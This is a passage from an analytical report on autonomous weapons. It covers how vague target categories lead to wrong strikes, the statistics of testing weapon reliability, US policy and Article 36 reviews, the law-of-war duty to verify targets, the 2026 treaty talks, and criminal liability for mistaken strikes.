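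Broad categories also make it easier for a weapon to act on vague labels. Link 16 describes objects at three levels, from a general category such as "air" through a type such as "fighter" to a specific model such as "F-18". Farrell's method selects the level that best fits the evidence. This works well for a person, who can see that "tracked vehicle" is less certain than "T-72". A weapon that attacks only T-72s would hold fire on a "tracked vehicle", but one set to attack any tracked vehicle would treat it as a target, even if it was an excavator that showed up poorly on the sensors.

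People can also trust the shared picture too much because they expect it to contain what they don't know themselves. Carlson assumed that Vincennes had a clearer view than he did, the crew of Gettysburg assumed that missing friendly labels were significant, and some Central Command staff assumed that Maven would detect old intelligence. A new sensor reading can sometimes expose such a mistake when the target category is narrow, as when a supposed radar site is transmitting nothing. But for a broader category like "building used by the enemy", a new image may show only the same building, so the error is more likely to remain undetected until the attack.

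Platforms could make these weaknesses easier to see by showing how many independent sources support a label, how old each source is and whether the track has been ambiguous since the last identification. An autonomous weapon could hold fire when any of these fell short of a set standard. Showing this information to human users may not be enough. CNN reported that commanders had warnings about outdated records before the Minab strike and approved the targets anyway.

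## How much testing would show that a weapon is reliable for a category?

Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the things it should leave alone. Broad categories need far more trials, because good results with one kind of vehicle in one setting are little evidence of how the weapon will perform with other kinds and in other settings. If people cannot agree on what belongs in a category, no number of trials can show that the weapon is reliable for it.

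### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has a true error rate of *p* per trial. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, testers can rule out any error rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred error-free trials give an upper bound of about 3%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

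Even a weapon that errs on average once in 3,000 trials, a third of the rate the requirement allows, has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials. Testers can still support the same claim after an error by running more trials, about 4,700 in total if there is one error and about 6,300 if there are two.

Each trial here is an encounter with something the weapon should not attack, so the result puts an upper limit on the false alarm rate. The share of strikes that are wrong can be much higher. In the invented tank example, with 20 tanks among 980 civilian vehicles, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make about 5% of strikes wrong. Getting that share below one in 1,000 would require a false alarm rate of about one in 50,000, and showing this would take about 155,000 trials without a false alarm.

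The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames of the same ten lorries are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

### Multiplying by conditions

Suppose the civilian vehicles in an area belong to five subtypes, such as lorries, buses, vans, tractors and excavators. They may appear against four backgrounds and from three viewing angles, which makes 60 combinations. To show an error rate below 0.1% for each combination separately, testers need 3,000 trials without an error per combination, or 180,000 in total.

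| Subtypes | Backgrounds | Viewing angles | Combinations | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 180,000 |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 800 | 2,400,000 |

The last row uses the numbers of vehicle types, scenes and depression angles in the Chinese radar dataset ATRNet-STAR.

Testers could instead spread 3,000 trials evenly over the 60 combinations. If the weapon made no errors, the results would support the claim for the average, but with only 50 trials per combination, the upper bound on the error rate for any single one would be about 6%. A weapon that attacked 5% of tractors seen from above in snow, and made no other errors, would have an average error rate below 0.1%. Over snowy farmland, its error rate could be up to 50 times the 0.1% that the tests appeared to support.

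Pooling trials from different conditions is reasonable when engineers have good evidence that the conditions don't affect accuracy. The colour of the ground, for example, shouldn't matter to a receiver that matches radar pulses. Pooling is harder to justify for image classifiers, whose accuracy fell sharply in new scenes and at new angles.

Testers also need trials with real targets to measure how often the weapon misses them. They can run fewer of these, because users can usually tolerate more misses than wrong attacks. About 30 trials without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below 10%.

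Choosing which conditions to test is difficult because nobody can test every possible image. Alblas and colleagues tried using AI to find the conditions in which a classifier fails. Their software groups test images by surroundings and describes each group in words, so that people can see where errors cluster. It detected disturbances that the researchers had deliberately added to photographs of dogs. With military vehicles, its descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers conclude that it cannot yet replace human inspection.

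### What simulation can replace

Most trials don't require anyone to fire a weapon. Testers can feed recorded sensor data to the software and count how often it would have attacked. In a simulation, the sensor data is generated too. This helps testers try many sun positions, speeds and approach angles, find failures cheaply, and decide which real trials to run.

A clean record in a simulator shows only that the error rate is low in the simulator. Suppose testers want to rule out an error rate above 0.1%. They run 300 trials both in simulation and on a range, and the weapon behaves identically in every pair. By the rule of three, its behaviour could still differ between the two in up to 1% of cases, ten times the rate they want to rule out, and running more trials in simulation alone would not reduce that 1%.

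Simulators also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. A simulation of Patriot would have predicted the 2003 shootdowns only if someone had included a friendly jet with a failed transponder, or interference between neighbouring radars.

Training on artificial data with the wrong physics can make a classifier less accurate. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, trained classifiers to recognise drones by the radar echoes of their rotor blades. Adding artificial echoes that did not match how rotors move cut accuracy from 84.6% to 78.0%. Adding physically realistic echoes instead raised it from 84.6% to 91.1%, but simply adding noise and small shifts to the original data worked just as well. All these figures come from a simulator.

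The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, recommends greater use of digital twins, detailed computer models of particular systems. In December 2025, it found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully reflect this and other leading practices, such as testing repeatedly during development.

### Categories without agreed labels

All these calculations assume that someone knows whether the weapon was right. Testers can arrange this for some hidden facts, for example by loading ammunition into three of 100 identical vans and counting how often the weapon picks those three.

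Testers can't do the same for "fighter" if analysts disagree about what the word means. If the labels in a test are wrong for 5% of people, a perfect weapon will appear to make errors 5% of the time, however many trials testers run, so the test can't show that its error rate is below 0.1%.

Testers can substitute something observable, such as "person wearing this uniform", but the result then covers only how well the weapon recognises the uniform.

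### What the US directive requires

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

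The directive's policy section gives no number for "sufficient confidence". It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a programme would need 300 error-free trials or 300,000.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review, such as those protecting a base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. Phalanx appears to qualify. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing.

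It is unclear whether the department met its deadline to update the directive. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The deadline had passed by the end of September.

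A Senate committee's defence bill would, if passed, turn parts of the policy into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would make the review process mandatory, set criteria for testing, require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. The database would help outside experts estimate error rates only if it also counted encounters in which nothing went wrong. The bill gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

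The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that congressional staff were negotiating a compromise with the House version. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't enact a final one by 3 January 2027.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policies.

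Article 36 doesn't specify a testing method, sample size or pass mark. But lawyers can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish lawful targets without knowing how often it makes mistakes and under what conditions. A review based on tests against tanks in a desert therefore gives little support for using the same weapon against "military vehicles" in a town.

Reviews can also be quick. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo under which legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough to study existing test results, but not to collect a large set of new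 ones. Drones are a fairly narrow target category, so the risk is smaller than for weapons that attack people or vehicles.

Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and little is public about the American process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 update, the Pentagon would not discuss the reviews. No armed force seems to have published an autonomous weapon's error rate together with the number of trials and the conditions under which they were run.

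### Holding fire when unsure

Nobody can test every condition, so designers try to make weapons hold fire in untested ones. One method is abstention, in which the classifier assigns no category if its highest score is too low.

Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, measured how this works for civilian vehicles overtaking cyclists. Their software sorts vehicles into six types, such as minivan and pickup truck, and labels a vehicle "unknown" if its top score is below 0.60. It also doesn't give a detailed label to vehicles that appear too small in the picture.

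On a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, the software labelled 94% of 3,805 vehicles correctly. That figure may be slightly too high, because some of the training images came from the same footage. In recordings from other places, the software labelled 89% of 311 vehicles correctly. Performance fell most for minivans, mainly because the software abstained on 25.0% of them, up from 2.4% in Ann Arbor.

Abstaining would be a fairly safe way for a weapon to fail, since it leads to missed targets instead of wrong strikes. But the test left out vehicles that were largely hidden or hard for people to classify, where abstention matters most. The second set of recordings also contained only ten commercial trucks. Even if the software had labelled all ten correctly, its error rate for trucks could still have been as high as 26%.

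Letting a classifier abstain doesn't help when it is confidently wrong, as the US Air Force's experimental program was. An unknown object can also get a high confidence score, so some designers add a separate check for anything that differs from the training data.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan tested such a check on simulated radar data. They trained a classifier on some kinds of flying object, including a bird, and then ran it on drones of other kinds. The classifier was 91–97% accurate on the kinds it was trained on. They scored the check using AUROC, which here is the chance that the check rates a random unknown object as more unusual than a random known one. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

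With the artificial training data that followed rotor physics, the check scored between 0.25 and 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5. It did worst when a racing drone was the only unknown, rating the drone as more unusual than a known object only about one time in four. Two experiments with the same pair of unknown drones fell on either side of chance, at 0.56 and 0.49.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan nevertheless call the method a success, because it could sort unknown drones into separate groups. That might help an analyst study new drones, but a weapon first has to detect that an object is unknown. The results cover one method in one simulator, and other methods may do better. Still, the results show that high accuracy on familiar objects is no evidence that software can reject unfamiliar ones.

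Rejection is also harder to test than ordinary recognition. The rule of three applies only if the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter, and nobody can draw a fair sample of objects that developers failed to anticipate. A check that rejects all 3,000 unfamiliar tractors in a test may still accept an unfamiliar crane.

### Limits on area, duration and target type

Users can also keep a weapon within its tested range by restricting where, when and against what it operates, which reduces the testing needed. If the weapon in the 60-combination example may attack only over open desert and from one angle, five combinations remain, and they need 15,000 clean trials instead of 180,000.

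A limit on area keeps out backgrounds and local vehicles that the weapon wasn't tested on, while a limit on duration reduces the chance that snow, nightfall or a column of refugees will change the scene after launch. A limit on target type prevents users from applying test results for tanks to lorries. Some governments want a treaty to require limits on area and duration.

These limits work only if the weapon can follow them. A drone that loses its position because of jamming may leave the permitted area without detecting it. The limits can also be correct at launch but out of date an hour later, so the weapon needs a way to stop when conditions change. A drone without a radio link would need software to detect the change, and testers would have to test that software too.

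### Retesting after updates

Retraining a classifier can change how it classifies any object, including those not in the new training images. Shaya's radar networks, for example, got worse at recognising ten vehicle types after training on images of 30 other types from new angles. Trials of the old version therefore can't establish the new version's error rate, although tests of unchanged parts, such as the warhead, remain useful.

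Developers can make retesting less work by running the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and examining the cases where the results differ. But if they keep choosing whichever version does best on those recordings, the score will gradually come to overstate how reliable the weapon is. They therefore need some fresh recordings for each update, and collecting these takes time, especially for an enemy's vehicles.

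The US directive requires testing of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. It requires a new senior review only if features such as the algorithms, targets or environment "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Adding pick-up trucks to the targets of a weapon approved for tanks would probably require a new review. It is less clear whether retraining the weapon on new pictures of tanks would require one, even though this might change how it classifies pick-ups.

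The September counter-drone memo similarly bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, ExecutiveGov reports. This saves work when nothing important has changed, but finding out whether a retrained classifier creates new risk may require new tests.

Test results can also go out of date when the software stays the same, because conditions change as a war goes on, as Colijn and Podar note. The US directive therefore requires monitoring to identify when a new environment calls for more tests. It is uncertain how consistently this will happen. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to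 KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

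## What does the law of war require of a target category?

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that each thing they attack is a lawful target. It does not list the categories that an autonomous weapon may attack. People can do most of the checking before launch if the category is "enemy air-defence radar", but if it is "vehicle serving the enemy" or "fighter", much depends on facts that nobody can know until the weapon has found something to attack.

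### The duty to verify

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the First Additional Protocol, people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives and that no rule in the Protocol protects them. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary law, which binds countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States. At the drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically fulfil the duty. The British military manual takes the wider view that now prevails, and applies the duty to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, down to a single soldier.

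"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones such as the danger to a reconnaissance patrol. The drafters rejected a stricter version that would have required attackers to ensure that every target was military. An attacker who checks properly but still makes a mistake has therefore not breached the duty.

Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain treats a possible civilian as a civilian only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification.

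A weapon can fail even the Norwegian standard of "more likely than not" for some targets while meeting it on average. In the invented tank example, 66% of the vehicles the weapon strikes are tanks, but those that barely pass the threshold are much less likely to be tanks than those with high scores. On the curve used earlier for that classifier, a score at the threshold is about 4.8 times as common among tanks as among other vehicles. Multiplying this by the starting odds of 20 to 980 gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance that a vehicle with that score is a tank.

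For every strike to meet the Norwegian standard, users would have to raise the threshold until the weapon detected 84% of tanks instead of 95%. Wrong strikes would fall from 9.8 to about 2.7, and precision would rise to 86%. A weapon's average precision therefore can't show whether each strike is certain enough to be lawful.

### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks:

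- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- judging how reliable that information is
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective
- individuation, which means confirming that the thing about to be attacked is the thing that the other three tasks were about

Suppose an air force plans to attack a rocket launcher in a wood. Its staff collect drone images and intercepted radio messages, then check how old they are and whether they support each other. A legal adviser confirms that an enemy rocket launcher is a military objective. Just before firing, the pilot confirms that the vehicle in view is the launcher and not a lorry under a tarpaulin. NATO procedures spread target verification over similar stages, and Sari finds that no stage before this last check completes it.

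The last check matters because, on Sari's reading, the duty concerns the actual object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't help if the vehicle is a lorry. Court decisions support this reading, as does the wording of the Article, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and not to kinds of objective. When the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of the zones hit made the attacks lawful.

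On this reading, the duty to verify continues after launch until the weapon has picked out its target, because people who launch an autonomous weapon to search for a category do not yet have a particular object to verify. Military manuals already treat verification as continuous for ordinary attacks. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it moves elsewhere.

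### Two weapons compared

Sari shows how people and machines might share the work by comparing a weapon modelled on Harpy with one modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. The pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and chooses among them.

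| Task | Harpy | More autonomous SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of hostile radar signals, and the weapon detects signals in its area | People build the target profiles, and the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon applies that standard | The same, but the weapon compares learned visual features |
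| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon matches one signal and strikes | The weapon chooses among several objects and tracks one until impact |

Sari considers Harpy's role in identifying targets modest. Harpy confirms its target by the radar signal that defines the category, and according to the manufacturer it breaks off the attack if the signal stops. The camera-guided weapon has to use appearance as a substitute for the legal category. If it also adjusted its criteria for recognising a self-propelled gun during the flight, it would be partly changing a category that people had approved.

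Both examples involve objects that are military by nature, so people can finish the legal characterisation in advance. They couldn't do that for "vehicle serving the enemy", because whether a van belongs in that category depends on its current use. The weapon would have to assess that use, and so do part of the legal characterisation as well as the individuation.

### Must people finish the legal checks before launch?

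According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), people may give technical tasks to a machine but must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make that judgement beforehand for every possible strike. This means considering anything that might trigger the weapon wherever and whenever it is active, and allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC says this is possible only with strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings.

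Sari objects that operators cannot verify a target that nobody has found yet. If the law required people to complete every legal check before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not go that far. The alternative is to let a machine carry out some of the checks. Sari argues that Article 57 allows this, because it makes people responsible for verification without specifying which tools they must use. For example, a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low would be applying the presumption that a doubtful target is civilian. But if people could feasibly verify the target better, the duty would require them to take part.

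The two positions are closer than this suggests. The ICRC also wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible, and to be able to cancel it. Both positions would allow a weapon to choose among ships in an area where every ship is an enemy warship. If the area also contained fishing boats, the ICRC would expect users not to launch if a fishing boat could foreseeably trigger a strike, whereas Sari would ask how reliably the weapon could tell the ships apart. Error rates therefore matter more to Sari's argument than to the ICRC's.

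Sari's argument also creates a practical problem. Attackers may not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They can't estimate that harm until they know which tank the weapon will hit, since one tank may be in an empty field and another beside a clinic. Sari sees three solutions:

- The weapon sends its data to a person, who makes the judgement. This slows the attack and needs a radio link.
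- The weapon makes the judgement itself, which is beyond current systems.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This asks less of the software but rules out many lawful attacks.

The third also protects only the civilians whom the weapon can detect, and a camera may miss people inside a building.

### When does correct recognition settle the matter?

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel where troops are staying.

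For narrow categories such as tanks, recognizing the target correctly nearly settles whether it is lawful. A working enemy tank almost always meets both conditions, whatever it is doing at the time. A burnt-out tank does not, because attacking it would bring no advantage, and the weapon also needs some way to exclude tanks that its own side has captured. Planners can list these limited exceptions, and testers can include them in trials.

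Recognizing an object is much weaker evidence that it is a military objective when its status can change without its appearance changing, as with the ICRC's example of a bus. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that searches for a type of military submarine with one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the submarine's signature, but civilians may be fleeing in the same kind of truck. The status of a bridge that the enemy is about to cross is even harder to judge, because the attacker has to know what the enemy intends.

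When the targets are people, identical actions can have different legal consequences. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities. A white flag is also ambiguous, since Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. A weapon could hold fire whichever meaning was intended, but no similar rule would reveal the thief's motive.

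The number of weapons can also matter. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that sending a large swarm of weapons that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could break this rule, because the weapons might keep striking soldiers who are out of the fight until nobody is left.

### Wood's case that critics misread distinction

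Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that isn't in the law. Distinction mainly governs how people use weapons. A weapon that would make mistakes in a town may still be lawful in a desert, so its limitations don't justify a general ban.

Wood says that for weapons used against equipment, distinction is largely a matter of recognising objects. If an anti-tank weapon might also attack heavy construction vehicles, using it where they are present could be unlawful, but Wood thinks it is not necessarily so. It depends on how important the tanks are, whether a more discriminating weapon is available, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

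Wood makes a similar argument about people. Like Trabucco and Heller, Wood thinks a weapon only has to recognise clear signs of surrender. The law also protects soldiers who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is unconscious when a helicopter crew can't, and the law judges each by the information reasonably available at the time. Wood concludes that a weapon isn't unlawful just because it makes an enemy's condition hard to determine.

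Critics can reply that the law does prohibit some weapons as such. Article 51 of the Protocol bans attacks with a weapon that attackers can't direct at a specific military objective, a rule Wood also quotes. The ICRC argues that if users can't understand or predict what will trigger a weapon, activating it is like firing blind. The ICRC thinks this probably applies to any weapon whose software keeps learning during an attack. The identical white vans in the earlier example are a simpler case, because users can't direct a weapon at the right vans if it can't tell them apart.

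This reply counts against some weapons but not against autonomous weapons in general. The ICRC itself uses a weapon's normal or expected use to judge whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and a weapons review considers the same thing. A weapon that detects human figures might be indiscriminate if its makers intended it for towns, but not if they intended it for a trench line without civilians.

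The sharper disagreement is about weapons that work but make foreseeable mistakes. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the invented tank example, planners would expect to hit 19 tanks and about ten civilian vehicles. The ICRC would forbid that attack, but Wood would allow it if the tanks were important enough and no better weapon was available.

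The ICRC has the stronger argument when planners expect mistakes on this scale. The rule against excessive harm concerns incidental damage from an attack on a military objective, as Sari also stresses. When a weapon dives at a bulldozer, there may be no military objective nearby, so the damage may not be incidental to anything. But the ICRC doesn't say how likely a mistake must be before users should "reasonably" expect it, so it is unclear whether the hypothetical radar weapon's rate of about one wrong strike in ten searches would be too high.

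Wood's comparison with the helicopter crew also has a limit. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions when they choose which weapon to send. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse them from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could have shown that a soldier was unconscious, commanders can't excuse not knowing this on the grounds that they sent a weapon that doesn't check for it.

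Wood's argument is strongest for wars between regular armies with uniforms and distinctive vehicles. Wood separately discusses conflicts in which fighters look like civilians, because distinction is harder to apply there.

### Proposed limits on target types

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand and predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on area, duration and number of strikes. These rules would allow radar emitters and tanks as target categories but exclude "vehicle serving the enemy" and every category of person. "Any military vehicle" would be acceptable only if it left out requisitioned civilian vehicles.

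The ICRC's main precedent for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is the landmine. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most decided that these limits did not protect civilians enough, and in 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The ICRC also points to blinding laser weapons, which states banned before anyone had used them in battle, and argues that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would work best if it came equally early. If the account of Ukraine's 2024 test against Russian soldiers is right, that may no longer be possible. In August, ICRC (2026) also warned that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort.

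The GGE on LAWS, a United Nations expert group, has proposed much looser limits. The December 2025 draft in the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) says that states should make sure users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for example by restricting the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft doesn't specify which types of target are acceptable, so a state could comply by choosing a broad category and a small area. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report already said that states should limit target types, duration and scope.

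Sari notes that the text of 5 June 2026 moved measures on these matters to paragraphs 12A to 12D. Under that text, states must use such weapons only in accordance with the law of war, and human judgement and control are necessary but need not be constant or direct. The text also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this could mean that a person must make every legal judgement, as the ICRC believes, or only that a person must answer for the result. The wording therefore leaves the main dispute about verification unresolved.

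In August, the ICRC asked the group to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. It still called the existing draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. That month, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, but countries could not agree on what to do with it. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports that Ukraine, which uses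 and faces such weapons, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol.

Russia obstructed the talks most actively. Diplomats said its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. The United States also opposed binding rules. In the expert group, it had argued that the definition should exclude homing missiles fired at a target the operator has already chosen.

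The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The agreement doesn't specify whether the accord would be binding. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block a limit on target types.

Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, which is how the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came about. Such talks could produce a stricter treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

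## Who answers for a wrong strike when the category is vague?

A court can convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians only if that person intended the attack or, on some readings of the law, knowingly took the risk. A state can be responsible even if nobody had a guilty mind, but only if it has broken a rule. Some deaths from honest mistakes therefore go unpunished whatever the weapon. A vague target category makes the problem worse because investigators may be unable to show that anyone made a mistake.

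### Whose choices shape a strike?

Many people help determine what an autonomous weapon hits, and each can foresee different errors.

| Who | What they choose | What they can usually foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who define the category | What counts as a "tank" or a "fighter" | Which civilians or civilian objects fit the description |
| The data team | Which examples to collect and how to label them | Missing kinds of object and doubtful labels |
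| Developers and testers | How to train the software and what to test it on | Error rates and common confusions in the tested conditions |
| Whoever sets the threshold | What score is high enough for an attack | Roughly how many wrong strikes a looser setting adds |
| Legal reviewers and approving officials | Where, and against what, forces may use the weapon | Uses that the tests did not cover |
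| The commander and operator | When and where to launch | Civilians in the area, bad weather, departures from the manual |

These people rely on each other. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) notes that users may assume those before them acted in good faith, for example by testing the weapon properly. This is reasonable, since a commander can't recheck a training set, but it means perhaps no single person knows enough to foresee a particular mistake. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem" and expect similar difficulties with decision-support systems.

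Responsibility for a wrong strike can also be unclear without AI. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on ordinary strikes that kill civilians. In their description, the targeting specialist feels the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander trusts the estimate, and each can believe the fault lies elsewhere.

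Heller replies that involving more people can make it easier to find someone responsible, since only one of them needs to have known of the danger. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did, so Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

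Such a conviction would be difficult to obtain. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a helper must have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A programmer who hid a flaw to meet a deadline had no such purpose. If the officer is innocent, it is also unclear whose crime the programmer helped commit. SIPRI adds that war crimes need a link to an armed conflict, which may be hard to prove if the programmer finished the work before the war began.

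### When is a wrong strike a war crime?

The two main treaties define the crime differently. Under the First Additional Protocol, the attacker must act "wilfully", and the attack must cause death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute, the attacker must "intentionally" direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, but the attack need not hurt anyone. The table applies SIPRI's account of both treaties to invented cases in which a weapon meant for tanks hits a bus and kills passengers.

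| State of mind | Example | Protocol | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to hit civilians | Sets the weapon to attack buses | Crime | Crime |
| Is practically certain of it | Knows the weapon will hit buses on this road | Crime | Crime |
| Knows of a serious risk and goes ahead | Knows the software sometimes labels buses as tanks | Crime, according to the ICRC and international tribunals | Disputed |
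| Should have known | Ignored the manual, which warned about buses | No crime | No crime |
| Could not have known | Nobody had discovered the fault | No crime | No crime |

Common-law countries define recklessness as knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Civil-law countries have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which also requires the person to accept the possible result or be indifferent to it. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) states that the International Criminal Court reaffirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga. SIPRI treats the question as open, partly because the Statute's article on attacks against civilians uses a separate term, "intentionally".

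The dispute matters only for some weapons. The invented tank weapon makes nearly ten wrong strikes per search on average, so the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. A commander who knows this is practically certain of a wrong strike, which is enough under either treaty. The invented radar weapon has about a 9% chance of a wrong strike per search. A commander who launches it may be reckless at most, and possibly not even that if the risk is justified.

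A commander who has never seen test results may be only negligent. Criminal law can therefore treat people who don't know a weapon's error rate more leniently than those who do, which gives armed forces a reason not to measure it.

Accepting recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would close only part of the gap. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article by Marta Bo, who also co-wrote the SIPRI report. Bo concludes that most cases of people working with machines would not meet even this lower standard. Someone who trusts the machine too much, for example, may never become aware of the risk. National law can go further, since some countries criminalise certain negligent war crimes and others can discipline a soldier for carelessness.

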